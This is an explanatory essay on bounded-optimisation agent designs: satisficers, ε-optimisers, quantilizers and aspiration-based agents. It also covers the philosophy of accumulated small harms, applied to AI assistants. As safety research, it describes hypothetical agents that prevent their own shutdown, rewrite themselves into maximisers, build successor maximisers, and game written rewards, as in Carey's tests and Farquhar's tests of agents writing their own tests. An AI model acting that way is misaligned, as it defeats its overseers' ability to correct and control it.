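Suppose a machine's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Its utility is 1 if it has made them and 0 if it hasn't. It makes ten, counts them and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. An eleventh paperclip would add nothing, but *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by Nick Bostrom, points out that the machine always gains more by becoming surer that the ten exist than by stopping. If it could reach 99.999% by building better sensors and preventing anyone from switching it off, its expected utility would rise by 0.00099. A maximiser would do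 both, because its utility doesn't depend on the resources it uses or the people it obstructs.

An agent with a value threshold of 0.001 treats 99.9% and 99.999% as equally good, so it has no reason to take these measures. The threshold stands in for downsides that the designers left out of the agent's utility, not for a decision cost. If the extra measures lowered utility by 0.001, a maximiser would stop at 99.9% too, but nobody can list every such downside in advance.

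The protection depends on how sure the agent already is. If it is only 95% sure and extreme measures would take it to 99.9%, the gain is 0.049, far above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.05 would cover this case, but the agent might then stop at 95% even when a simple recount would have taken it to 99.9%. The argument also assumes that extreme measures are reliable. If seizing control of a factory had a 1% chance of ending with the paperclips destroyed, even a maximiser that was 99.9% sure would leave the factory alone.

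Another weakness is that the threshold removes the agent's reason to take extreme actions but does not forbid them. An ε-optimiser may take any action whose expected utility is within ε of the best, including the best action itself.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong, who also proposed the anti-Pascaline agent, developed this objection in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). His satisficer, a variant of Simon's, accepts any action that raises its expected utility to a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the level is 9, a 90% probability that it has made ten is enough.

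Armstrong argued that if this agent can rewrite its own program, it has an easy way to reach its target. In general,

E(U if an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U if an agent satisfices U),

because the maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. Suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach the target. Turning itself into a maximiser, and leaving the plan to the maximiser, would reach the target too. For an agent that can easily rewrite itself, this may be the simpler course. The exception is a world where other agents punish maximisers. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find very good rules to prevent this.

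The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. Several readers replied that an agent whose expected utility is already at the target has no reason to change. Another reader described a case where a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

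Sally could get the same result by deciding in advance to refuse the first prize and keeping to that plan. Armstrong concluded from this that a satisficer that chooses whole plans would often behave like a maximiser. But a reader pointed out that such an agent still has a choice whenever several plans reach the target. If Sally's target were 8.5, both plans would reach it, and she could take the 9 paperclips. She behaves more like a maximiser the nearer her target is to the best she can do.

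Some replies put the limit inside the utility function. Suppose Sally's utility rises by 1 for each paperclip up to nine and then stays at 9. Her expected utility is then 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she gains nothing by rewriting. The cap also protects her from bad gambles. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10, but the capped agent would much rather have nine for certain. Armstrong answered that the capped agent is already a maximiser. It therefore has the same fault as the machine that made ten paperclips, because it will always do more to be sure of reaching the cap.

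People also suggested rules for what the satisficer should do when several actions are good enough, which its definition leaves open. One was that it must never let its expected utility fall below the target in future. But a commenter on Armstrong's post noted that it could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, since its estimate can't fall if no more information arrives. Another was to forbid it to change its own code, but it might then build a separate maximiser, or a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself and keeps going after the satisficer has stopped. A rule against creating "a maximiser or something similar" would have to cover all of these, and nobody in the discussion knew how to write one.

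### How a small accepted loss can grow

Armstrong's satisficer may rewrite itself to optimise harder. An agent with a value threshold can also rewrite itself to do worse, and *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves how much worse. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues had shown that being able to rewrite itself does not harm a perfect maximiser, provided it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present utility function. Tětek and colleagues asked whether this also holds for a slightly imperfect agent.

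In their model, the agent acts at each time step and also selects the policy it will use at the next step, which can be its current one. Every step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies future utility by the discount factor γ for each step of delay. The largest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Changing policy affects the world and utility only through what the new policy does.

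An agent in this model can be imperfect in four ways:

- An ε-optimiser has the right utilities, probabilities and discount factor, but may choose any action whose expected total is within ε of the best. The total includes the results of the policies it will use later.
- An ε-misaligned agent maximises perfectly, but its utility at any step may differ from the right one by up to ε.
- An ε-ignorant agent maximises perfectly, but the probability it gives to any set of possible next observations may be wrong by up to ε.
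- An impatient agent maximises perfectly, but its discount factor is lower than the right one, γ*.

The theorem about ε-optimisers compares the policy in use at step t with the agent's original policy in the same situation. On average, the later policy is worse by at most

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The proof uses discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, t − 1 steps earlier. The agent accepts the loss if this discounted value is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). The second term is needed because no policy can lose more than the largest possible total.

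With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound doubles about every 69 steps. It is 0.027 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500 and 31 after 800, and it reaches the full 100 after about 917.

An agent can come close to losing this much. Suppose working yields a utility of 1 per step and idling yields 0. The agent adopts a series of policies that work for the first 917 steps and idle forever after. At step 918, it loses everything it could still have earned, which is worth 100 at that point. But discounted to the start, this loss is 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, or just under 0.01, so the agent was free to accept it.

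Rewriting causes the harm here because the rewritten agent no longer tests whether the difference between working and idling is large enough to matter. An agent that still applied its original threshold at step 918 would find a difference of 100 and go on working.

A smaller ε only delays the decline. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the point of total loss from about 917 steps to about 1,375. A lower discount factor makes total loss come sooner. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible total is 10, and the agent can lose all of it after 66 steps.

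The bound also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. With γ = 0.99, the agent could rewrite itself to idle forever if an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance happens at the first step. If the event occurs, the agent loses 99 almost immediately, but the expected loss is only 0.0099, which is within the threshold. An ε-optimiser may therefore neglect an unlikely disaster, as an agent with a probability threshold does, but only if the expected loss is at most ε.

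### Why the other errors stay the same size

The other three agents maximise perfectly, so they reject any new policy they expect to be worse. Discounting makes a distant loss smaller but not zero, so they still reject a change that would cause one. A misaligned agent may be wrong about which policy is best, but it chooses successors that are just as good by its own standard, so its error persists without growing.

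Suppose one action is worth 1 per step and another is worth 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. Its utilities are wrong by only 0.01, but it may take the worse action every time. With γ = 0.99, it would then lose 0.02 per step and 2 in total, which is the worst case for a misaligned agent. The table gives the bounds for all four, with ε = 0.01 for the first three. In the last row, k is the number of steps over which the agent's discounting halves the value of a reward, about 69 when γ = 0.99.

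| Agent | Bound on its loss | With γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at the start, 100 after about 917 steps |
| ε-misaligned | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 at every step |
| ε-ignorant | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 at every step |
| Impatient | about (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 867 out of 1,000 at every step, if γ* = 0.999 |

An error that doesn't grow can still do great harm from the start. Suppose a machine yields 1 per step until it breaks permanently. Careful use never breaks it, but careless use has a 2% chance of breaking it at each step. An agent that puts the chance at 1% either way may use it carelessly, and will lose about two thirds of the possible total. The effects of small errors in probability accumulate over the steps, whereas the ε-optimiser's 0.01 limits the loss over its whole future, as measured from the start.

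The impatient agent loses utility because it discounts the future too heavily. With γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry slightly more than half of the total weight, so the agent prefers a plan that gives a utility of 1 per step for 69 steps and 0 afterwards over one that gives 0 for 69 steps and 1 per step forever after. With the correct discount factor of 0.999, the first plan is worth about 67 and the second about 933. The agent would make the same mistake later on, but the mistake would not grow.

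When an agent has several of these faults, Tětek and colleagues add the bounds together. Only the part from imperfect optimisation increases with time.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues state that it doesn't imply every such agent will perform this badly. An ε-optimiser can adopt either the policy that idles from step 918 or one that never idles, and nothing in the model makes the first more likely. The model also sets a strict limit on every error. If an agent's errors were random, with large ones rarer than small ones, the analysis would be quite different, and Tětek and colleagues leave it to future work.

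The analysis assumes that the agent runs forever, that it can change itself in any way at any time, and that no human can correct it afterwards. An operator who noticed the idling machine at step 918 and restored its old program would end the loss. The analysis doesn't assume that the agent knows it is an ε-optimiser. An agent that knew this might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, though its reasoning about whether to do so could contain errors of the same size.

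How much the result matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really value a reward 917 steps away at a ten-thousandth of a reward now, then by their own standard the agent never loses more than 0.01. Tětek and colleagues accept this. The decline is a problem when the designers care about step 918 as much as step 1 and discount later rewards only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The loss then falls within the agent's threshold only because of a discount factor the designers chose for convenience.

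One repair would be to allow no tolerance when the agent decides whether to rewrite itself. With ε = 0, the theorem reduces to the result Everitt and colleagues proved, and the agent's performance doesn't decline. But the agent would then have to compare whole policies exactly, which is far more work than comparing single actions, and tolerances exist to avoid such work. Alternatively, the designers could require every new policy to stay within ε of the best at each later step, judged from that step. The policy that idles from step 918 would fail this test. But applying the test to a complicated program means predicting what it would do in every situation it might meet.

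### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Armstrong's satisficer and the ε-optimiser both define which actions are good enough but not how to choose among them. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to choose. Her agent, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of actions its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in its position. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Among these, actions that are common in the trusted distribution remain more likely to be picked than rare ones.

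This limits how often the agent can do anything strange, because a q-quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. Suppose a human factory manager has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing a rival's factory, which would do 1,000 units of harm. The manager's expected harm is 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of seizing the factory, so its expected harm is at most 0.1. A maximiser that gained anything by seizing the factory would do so every time, causing 1,000 units of harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even though we can't vouch for any particular apple.

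The size of a gain makes no difference to a quantilizer, because only the ranking counts. If seizing the factory raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.999%, it ranks above the ordinary actions. A 0.01-quantilizer then takes it with a probability of 1 in 10,000, just as it would if the gain were fifty percentage points. An agent with a threshold might ignore the last fraction of a percent, whereas a quantilizer takes it into account but can't pursue it reliably. When actions tie at the edge of the top fraction, some definitions break the tie arbitrarily. A formula in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to the trusted distribution.

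Quantilizing also addresses Armstrong's concern. As MIRI points out, building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If people in a quantilizer's position almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, however much expected utility it would gain.

The designers can work out q from how much harm the trusted behaviour already does. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the agent's true performance into the reward the designers wrote down and a hidden part that they forgot. If the hidden part is never positive and costs the trusted distribution at most k on average, then

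true performance of a q-quantilizer ≥ its average written reward − k/q.

Suppose the trusted actions have an average written reward of 5, the top 10% average 8 and the top 1% average 9. If k is 0.05, the guarantee is 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 for imitating the trusted distribution, 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 for q = 0.1, and 9 − 5 = 4 for q = 0.01, so the designers should choose q = 0.1. If k is only 0.001, the guarantee for q = 0.01 rises to 9 − 0.1 = 8.9, the best of the three.

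If there is a limit on how good the hidden part can be, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Without that limit, only plain imitation guarantees anything. Great hidden benefits in some trusted actions may offset hidden harm in others on average, and a quantilizer might select the harmful actions and leave out the rest.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which a maximiser could earn a high written reward without doing what the designer wanted:

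- In a driving task, the car had to escape from between two hills quickly, but the written reward was for being far to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but earned its written reward by leaning forward. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over.
- In a pinball game, the written reward was the score, and the hidden part was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped it there and let it bounce indefinitely.

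The trusted distributions came from recordings of people performing the tasks. The quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest written reward, and they beat the maximiser on all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better at hopping than an agent that imitated every recording, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than that agent at driving and at pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings and only approximated a true quantilizer, which may explain part of the shortfall. Still, the tests are much stronger evidence that maximising a flawed reward is dangerous than that quantilizing is better than copying people.

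Repeated decisions are harder for a quantilizer. Over 10,000 factory decisions, the human manager has about a 1% chance of seizing the factory at some point, while the quantilizer's chance may be as high as 63%. The agent can instead rank whole policies, so that it quantilizes only once, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over policies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* models an agent acting over many steps and gives an algorithm that finds the agent's policy in polynomial time. Neither approach explains where a trusted distribution would come from, a question raised in *Embedded Agency*. A record of what people do is a natural candidate for factory management, but no such record exists for a task that nobody has done.

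### Aiming for a range

An aspiration-based agent acts so that the expected total of some measured quantity falls within a range set by its designers. It does not need a trusted distribution. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe an algorithm for such agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The algorithm can handle several quantities at once, as in an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

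Suppose the agent has a target for a single quantity, such as an expected total of exactly 10 paperclips, and its machine has two settings. The algorithm first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach after each action, which are 4 and 8 for setting A and 12 and 20 for setting B. The agent then picks an action by any method it likes, say setting A. The closest it can get to 10 with A is 8, so it needs a second action to compensate. With B it can get as close as 12. It tosses a fair coin to choose between them, because the average of 8 and 12 is 10. It then aims for 8 if the coin picks A or 12 if it picks B, and repeats the process at each later step. If a third setting could lead to any expected total from 7 to 15, the agent could use that setting without tossing a coin.

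Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total falls within the range if the range is attainable and the agent's model of its environment is correct. The guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the agent ends up aiming for 8 or 12 rather than 10. An agent would also average 10 paperclips if it had a 1% chance of following an extreme plan that makes 1,000 and otherwise made none.

An action that hits the range can therefore still be unsafe, so Dima and colleagues add criteria for choosing among the actions that qualify. One criterion favours totals that vary little, which would count against the extreme plan. Another, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world after acting if it tried. A third measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as the behaviour of people doing similar tasks. They advise against fully optimising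 any criterion, since an agent that minimised an imperfect safety measure could go wrong like any other maximiser. Instead, the agent chooses partly at random and is more likely to pick actions that do better on the criteria.

How this agent treats the last fraction of a percent depends on the top of its target range. If it aims for a probability of success between 99% and 99.9%, a plan that succeeds 99.999% of the time is outside the range, and the agent could use it only by mixing it with something worse. The remaining gain has no value to the agent, but its designers have to accept that it may deliberately risk failure. If the range runs from 99% to the highest attainable probability, the agent starts out as a satisficer, which can choose the extreme plan but has no reason to prefer it. The algorithm tends to narrow the range over time, so the top may later drop below the maximum and exclude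 such plans.

The published experiments concern speed and don't test whether the agent avoids harmful actions. On randomly generated problems, the number of rounds the agent needed to prepare its calculations grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. Early results suggested that an agent could also learn to do this by trial and error when there was only one quantity. The proof covers only an agent that keeps running the algorithm. If one of the available actions were to build a maximiser, the agent could take it with a small probability, just as it could choose the plan for 1,000 paperclips.

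### Limiting the planning horizon

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that designs that optimise "less strongly" restrict an agent's planning in harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. It predicts, without measuring it, that the loss of performance will be too large to justify using these designs as a safeguard. In the example with trusted actions averaging 5, a 0.1-quantilizer gives up only 1 unit of written reward compared with a 0.01-quantilizer, but a developer competing on performance might find even that too much. For aspiration-based agents, the objection is weaker when the task has a natural stopping point, such as ten pieces of fruit, than when the user would always like more.

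The paper is more favourable to myopic training, in which the system learns nothing from outcomes beyond a fixed horizon. Training therefore gives it no incentive to develop elaborate plans whose benefits come after that horizon. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which the agent also receives approval for its individual steps. They found that it can prevent language-model agents from learning unintended multi-step strategies for earning rewards, including in a task where an agent writes software and the tests for it.

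A myopically trained agent may still pursue tiny gains if it can get them within its horizon and the step earns approval, but it is less likely to learn to spend fifty steps acquiring resources first. A short horizon could also make self-modification riskier. In the model of Tětek and colleagues, an ε-optimiser declines faster when its discount factor is lower, because it gives less weight to what its successors will do. The agent in that model decides for itself whether to change its policy, so the result applies to a myopically trained system only if that system can do the same.

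## Small effects repeated across many decisions and many copies

A loss that an agent tolerates can grow when the agent rewrites itself. Even a loss that stays the same size can do great damage if enough agents accept it or one agent accepts it often enough. Moral philosophers have argued about these accumulated harms since the 1980s, mostly using cases where no single act seems to hurt anyone.

### The Harmless Torturers

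In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Later, each torturer instead pressed a button that turned the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffered as much as before, but no torturer made anyone's pain noticeably worse, so each could claim to be harmless.

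Parfit thought an act could be wrong because of its effects even if nobody could notice them. He gave the example of a thousand wounded, thirsty men in the desert and a thousand people who can each add a pint of water to a cart, which will be shared equally among the men. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, another pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice. If an unnoticeable change can't relieve thirst, then 101 pints are no better than 100, 102 are no better than 101, and so on, until a whole pint each is no better than a tenth. That is absurd, so either pain can lessen by an unnoticeable amount, or "at least as bad as" doesn't carry over from one step to the next, like the coffee drinker's indifference. Parfit preferred the first answer, because people make small mistakes about their own experiences in other ways too.

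On that answer, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and the total equals the pain he used to inflict on one. But Parfit knew that many people would reject this, because they think a lone torturer would do nothing wrong by pressing his button once if the victims were already in pain from natural causes. Parfit therefore preferred to say that each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering.

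In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks what puts him in that group. If his button makes no difference to the pain, he can deny that he is one of the people who cause it. The philosopher Christopher Kutz answers that people share responsibility for a joint project when they intend to contribute to it. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other may owe the gardener an apology too. Nefsky replies that the second friend still did nothing that friend ought not to have done. In her view, appeals to fairness or taking part can't give someone a reason to act unless the act could play a significant role in bringing about the outcome. She defends this point again in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023). In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit abandoned his own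 appeal to groups and wrote that we never need it.

### Must some step make a difference?

Kagan (2011) tries to show in *Do I Make a Difference?* that each act might matter on its own. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 causes the farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so her purchase causes one death in expectation. Kagan calls this a triggering case, and ordinary expected utility calculations account for it.

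Kagan argues that at least one turn of a switch on the torture machine must also trigger a change in what the victim feels, though none seems to. With no switches turned, the victim says that he is not in pain, and with a thousand turned, he says that he is. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, he would have to give the same answer at all of them, so at least one step must feel different. The change may be so slight that he reports mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. He might also notice no difference when he compares the two settings directly, yet find that only one of them feels the same as no current at all.

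Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year. According to *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr, 2024), she exposed serious gaps in his argument without showing that his conclusion was false. Gunnemyr thinks our best theories of vagueness imply that every such case has a threshold, but not that anyone could perceive it. Kagan's argument needs either the controversial assumption that if we can't tell setting A from B, or B from C, then we can't tell A from C, or the assumption that comparing two settings with a third will always reveal a difference. If only perceptible differences matter, as Kagan believes about pain, crossing a threshold that nobody can perceive need not do any harm that matters.

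Nefsky also doubts that expected value settles the matter even where thresholds exist. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that she draws on Budolfson's point that a supply chain may contain buffers, such as surplus stock that absorbs small changes in demand. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* challenges Kagan and Parfit on this issue. If a shopper has good reason to think that her chance of triggering an order of 25 birds is 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 25, she should expect to cause only 0.025 deaths. She is still calculating expected value, but with a corrected probability. Kagan agrees that if a light at the counter showed when a purchase would change nothing, he would not object to buying a chicken then.

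### The same problem within one life

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes one man who makes a long series of small choices. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and can't feel the difference between adjacent settings. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. Every step looks worth taking, yet the last setting is agony, and he would give up all the money to return to 0.

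His preferences are circular, like those of the shopping agent that compares laptops feature by feature, because he counts the payment at every step but never the added pain. Suppose instead that the pain at setting s lowers his utility by s²/1,000, whether or not he notices each increase, and each payment adds 0.5. The pain added by the step from 249 to 250 lowers his utility by 0.499, and the next step's by 0.501, so he should stop at 250, with a net gain of 62.5. If he ignores any increase in pain below 2, he will take all thousand steps and end up with a net loss of 500, because even the last step adds only 1.999.

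This solution is available only if pain can increase unnoticed. If it can't, some philosophers would treat the puzzle as a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and reject the claim that each step is worth taking. Asgeirsson argues in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that this won't work, because the claim follows from how Quinn set up the case. White (2017) instead has the man reason from a hypothetical plan. He should choose a number of steps that would be reasonable for the series as a whole, take them and stop, even though one more step would look better when he gets there. White also describes the general conditions that call for this kind of reasoning, to try to show that it isn't just a trick for solving one puzzle.

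### One model, ten million emails

An AI model's developer is in a similar position. Suppose an assistant writes ten million emails for its users, and each is about ten words longer than it needs to be. The sender hardly minds. The recipient spends an extra two and a half seconds reading, which lowers utility by 0.001, and the assistant ignores effects that small. Over ten million emails, the ignored effects lower utility by 10,000, and recipients lose almost 7,000 hours.

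The harm would be much smaller if the assistant's errors were random. If each email were as likely to help the recipient by 0.001 as to harm them by the same amount, independently of the others, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, leaving a net gain or loss of about 3. But copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds. If one copy tends to write too much, the others probably do too, so the harm adds up.

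Correlation also removes some of the philosophers' difficulties. Each of the thousand torturers controls one button and can ask what difference his own makes. The developer who trains the model is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned the same switch a thousand times himself. A single choice about training affects all ten million emails, so nobody has to decide who belongs to the group.

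It might seem to follow that a model used so widely should never ignore a harm of 0.001. But the assistant would have to check each draft for unnecessary words, and it would pay for that check ten million times as well. If h is the harm that a check prevents, c is what the check costs and N is the number of emails, checking them all gains

N(h − c).

A larger N makes the result larger but can't change its sign.

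| Cost of one check | Net gain from checking one email | Net gain from checking ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.001 | −10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | +0.0009 | +9,000 |

When each check uses up 0.002 units of value to prevent 0.001 units of harm, the assistant is right to ignore the harm however many emails it writes. Over ten million emails, the neglected harm adds up to 10,000 units, but preventing it would use up 20,000.

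### When scale changes the answer

Scale does matter if the threshold wasn't based on the effort of checking. Suppose a designer told the assistant to ignore effects below 0.001 because the number looked small, when the effort of checking is worth only 0.0001. The assistant loses 0.0009 on every email. The threshold was wrong from the first email, but correcting it takes an engineer's time. If that time is worth 100 units, the correction is worthwhile only if the assistant will write more than about 111,000 emails.

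Scale also matters if a single fix works for every copy. Suppose that for 500 units the developer could train the assistant to write ten words fewer, with no need for checks afterwards. No copy could justify spending 500 to save one recipient 0.001, but the developer should do it if the assistant will write more than 500,000 emails. If the fix costs F once and r every time the assistant writes an email, it is worth making when

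N(h − r) > F.

The same reasoning applies to research. For the delivery company testing two schedules, the smallest gap worth detecting was proportional to the cube root of the cost of a trial. If the result will guide N equally important decisions instead of one, the cost of each trial is spread over N decisions, and the gap shrinks by a factor of the cube root of N. For ten million decisions, it becomes about 215 times smaller. However, this only works if the same option is better in every case. If the better choice varies from one user to the next, the assistant has to investigate each case separately, and the benefit in that case alone has to justify the investigation.

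A threshold per decision and a threshold per policy therefore solve different problems. The assistant should compare the harm from the email it is writing with the effort of checking that email, while the developer should compare the total harm from all the emails with the effort of changing how the assistant writes. The developer should not apply the assistant's threshold of 0.001 to that total, because it would then have to investigate any habit that harmed recipients by an average of more than a ten-billionth of a unit per email, however much work the investigation took.

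The third exception is when total harm jumps at a threshold. Suppose the extra words do no harm until more than five million emails contain them. Recipients then turn on filters that also block useful messages, causing a loss of 10,000. A check now costs 0.0015. The loss averages 0.001 per email across all ten million, so checking appears to cost more than it saves. But the developer can prevent the whole loss by checking only half of the emails, which costs 7,500 and saves 2,500 overall.

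A copy that takes the other emails as given would miss this. There are millions more emails than it takes to trigger the filters, so its own makes no difference. The average of 0.001 is also misleading, because it isn't the effect of any particular email. Parfit warned against dividing a total effect this way, using the example of a rescue in which four people are enough to save a hundred miners. If a fifth person joins them, his share is 20 lives, which seems better than saving ten people elsewhere on his own. But the other four would have saved the miners without him, and the ten people die because he didn't go to them.

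A tipping point helps the developer only if she knows roughly where it is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere up to ten million emails, each check lowers the chance of reaching it by one in ten million, and that reduction is worth 0.001. She is then in the same position as Kagan's shopper, and checks at 0.0015 each are again not worth making. If the filters turn on only after twenty million emails, the checks save nothing.

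### Treating a response as a policy

Many people may send an assistant the same message for different reasons, and the assistant often can't tell which reason applies. Its response then works as a policy for everyone who sends that message. Suppose a million people ask a question, the answer is worth 0.001 units to each of them, and ten will use it to cause 200 units of harm each. Answering produces 1,000 units of benefit and 2,000 of harm, so the assistant shouldn't answer.

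The assistant can reach the same conclusion from a single conversation. The chance that this user will cause harm is 1 in 100,000, so the expected harm is 0.002, twice the benefit. Thinking about a million users doesn't change the calculation, but it stops the assistant from rounding 1 in 100,000 down to zero. Parfit made this point about nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Because a reactor has many components running every day, ignoring each risk would be the same mistake as considering the damaged roof's supports one at a time.

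Choosing a policy for all copies sometimes gives a different answer from choosing for each copy separately. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose a file format without communicating. The result is worth 5 if both use the old format, 8 if both use the new one, and nothing if they use different formats. A copy that expects the other to use the old format should use it too, so both can keep choosing the worse format even though each is choosing correctly given what it expects. A designer choosing for both would pick the new one. Parfit advises people in this situation to ask whether they belong to a group that could do better together, and whether they could persuade the group to do so. Copies of the same program don't need persuading if the designer can change what they all do.

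### Small losses for the chooser, large effects on others

In the email example, the sender hardly minded the extra words. This is common, because an option close to the chooser's best one is usually almost as good for the chooser, but its effects on other people may be much larger. The economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of recessions on this difference in *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia* (1985).

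Suppose the money supply falls by 2%. If every firm cut its prices and wages by 2%, customers could buy as much as before. But a firm that leaves them unchanged is still close to its best choice, so it loses very little profit. If enough firms do this, prices stay too high for the money available, sales fall and people lose their jobs. In Akerlof and Yellen's model, each of these firms' losses is proportional to the square of the change in the money supply, while the effect on output and employment is proportional to the change itself. Halving the change therefore divides each firm's loss by four but only halves the effect on the economy.

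The reason is that a smooth curve is flat at its highest point. Let f(x) be the chooser's utility from choice x, and let x* be its best choice. The slope f′(x*) is zero, so for a small error d,

f(x* + d) ≈ f(x*) + ½f″(x*)d².

The loss depends on d², which makes it second-order. Let g(x) be the effect on everyone else. Nothing makes g flat at the point that is best for the chooser, so

g(x* + d) ≈ g(x*) + g′(x*)d,

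and the effect on others is first-order.

For the emails, suppose that the sender loses 0.000001d² in utility when a draft is d words away from their preferred length, and that the recipient loses 0.0001 for each extra word. Ten extra words then lose the sender 0.0001 and the recipient 0.001, ten times as much. If the assistant considers only the sender's utility and ignores losses of up to 0.0001, it may add ten words to every email. A threshold a hundred times smaller still allows one extra word, so the recipient's loss becomes only ten times smaller and is now a hundred times the sender's.

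A threshold for ignoring small differences can reflect the real effort of making a decision and still be too high, because it may leave out effects on other people. If revising its prices would cost a firm more than it would gain in profit, the firm is better off leaving them alone, but its workers and customers may lose far more than the revision would have cost.

Because the curve is flat, an assistant can also help other people with little loss to its user. Cutting an email to 50 words below the sender's preferred length lowers the sender's utility by 0.0025 and raises the recipient's by 0.005. That length maximizes their combined utility, which is flat around it. Ten extra words would lower the combined utility by only 0.0001, so an assistant that applies its threshold to combined utility can safely ignore much larger errors in length than one that considers only the sender.
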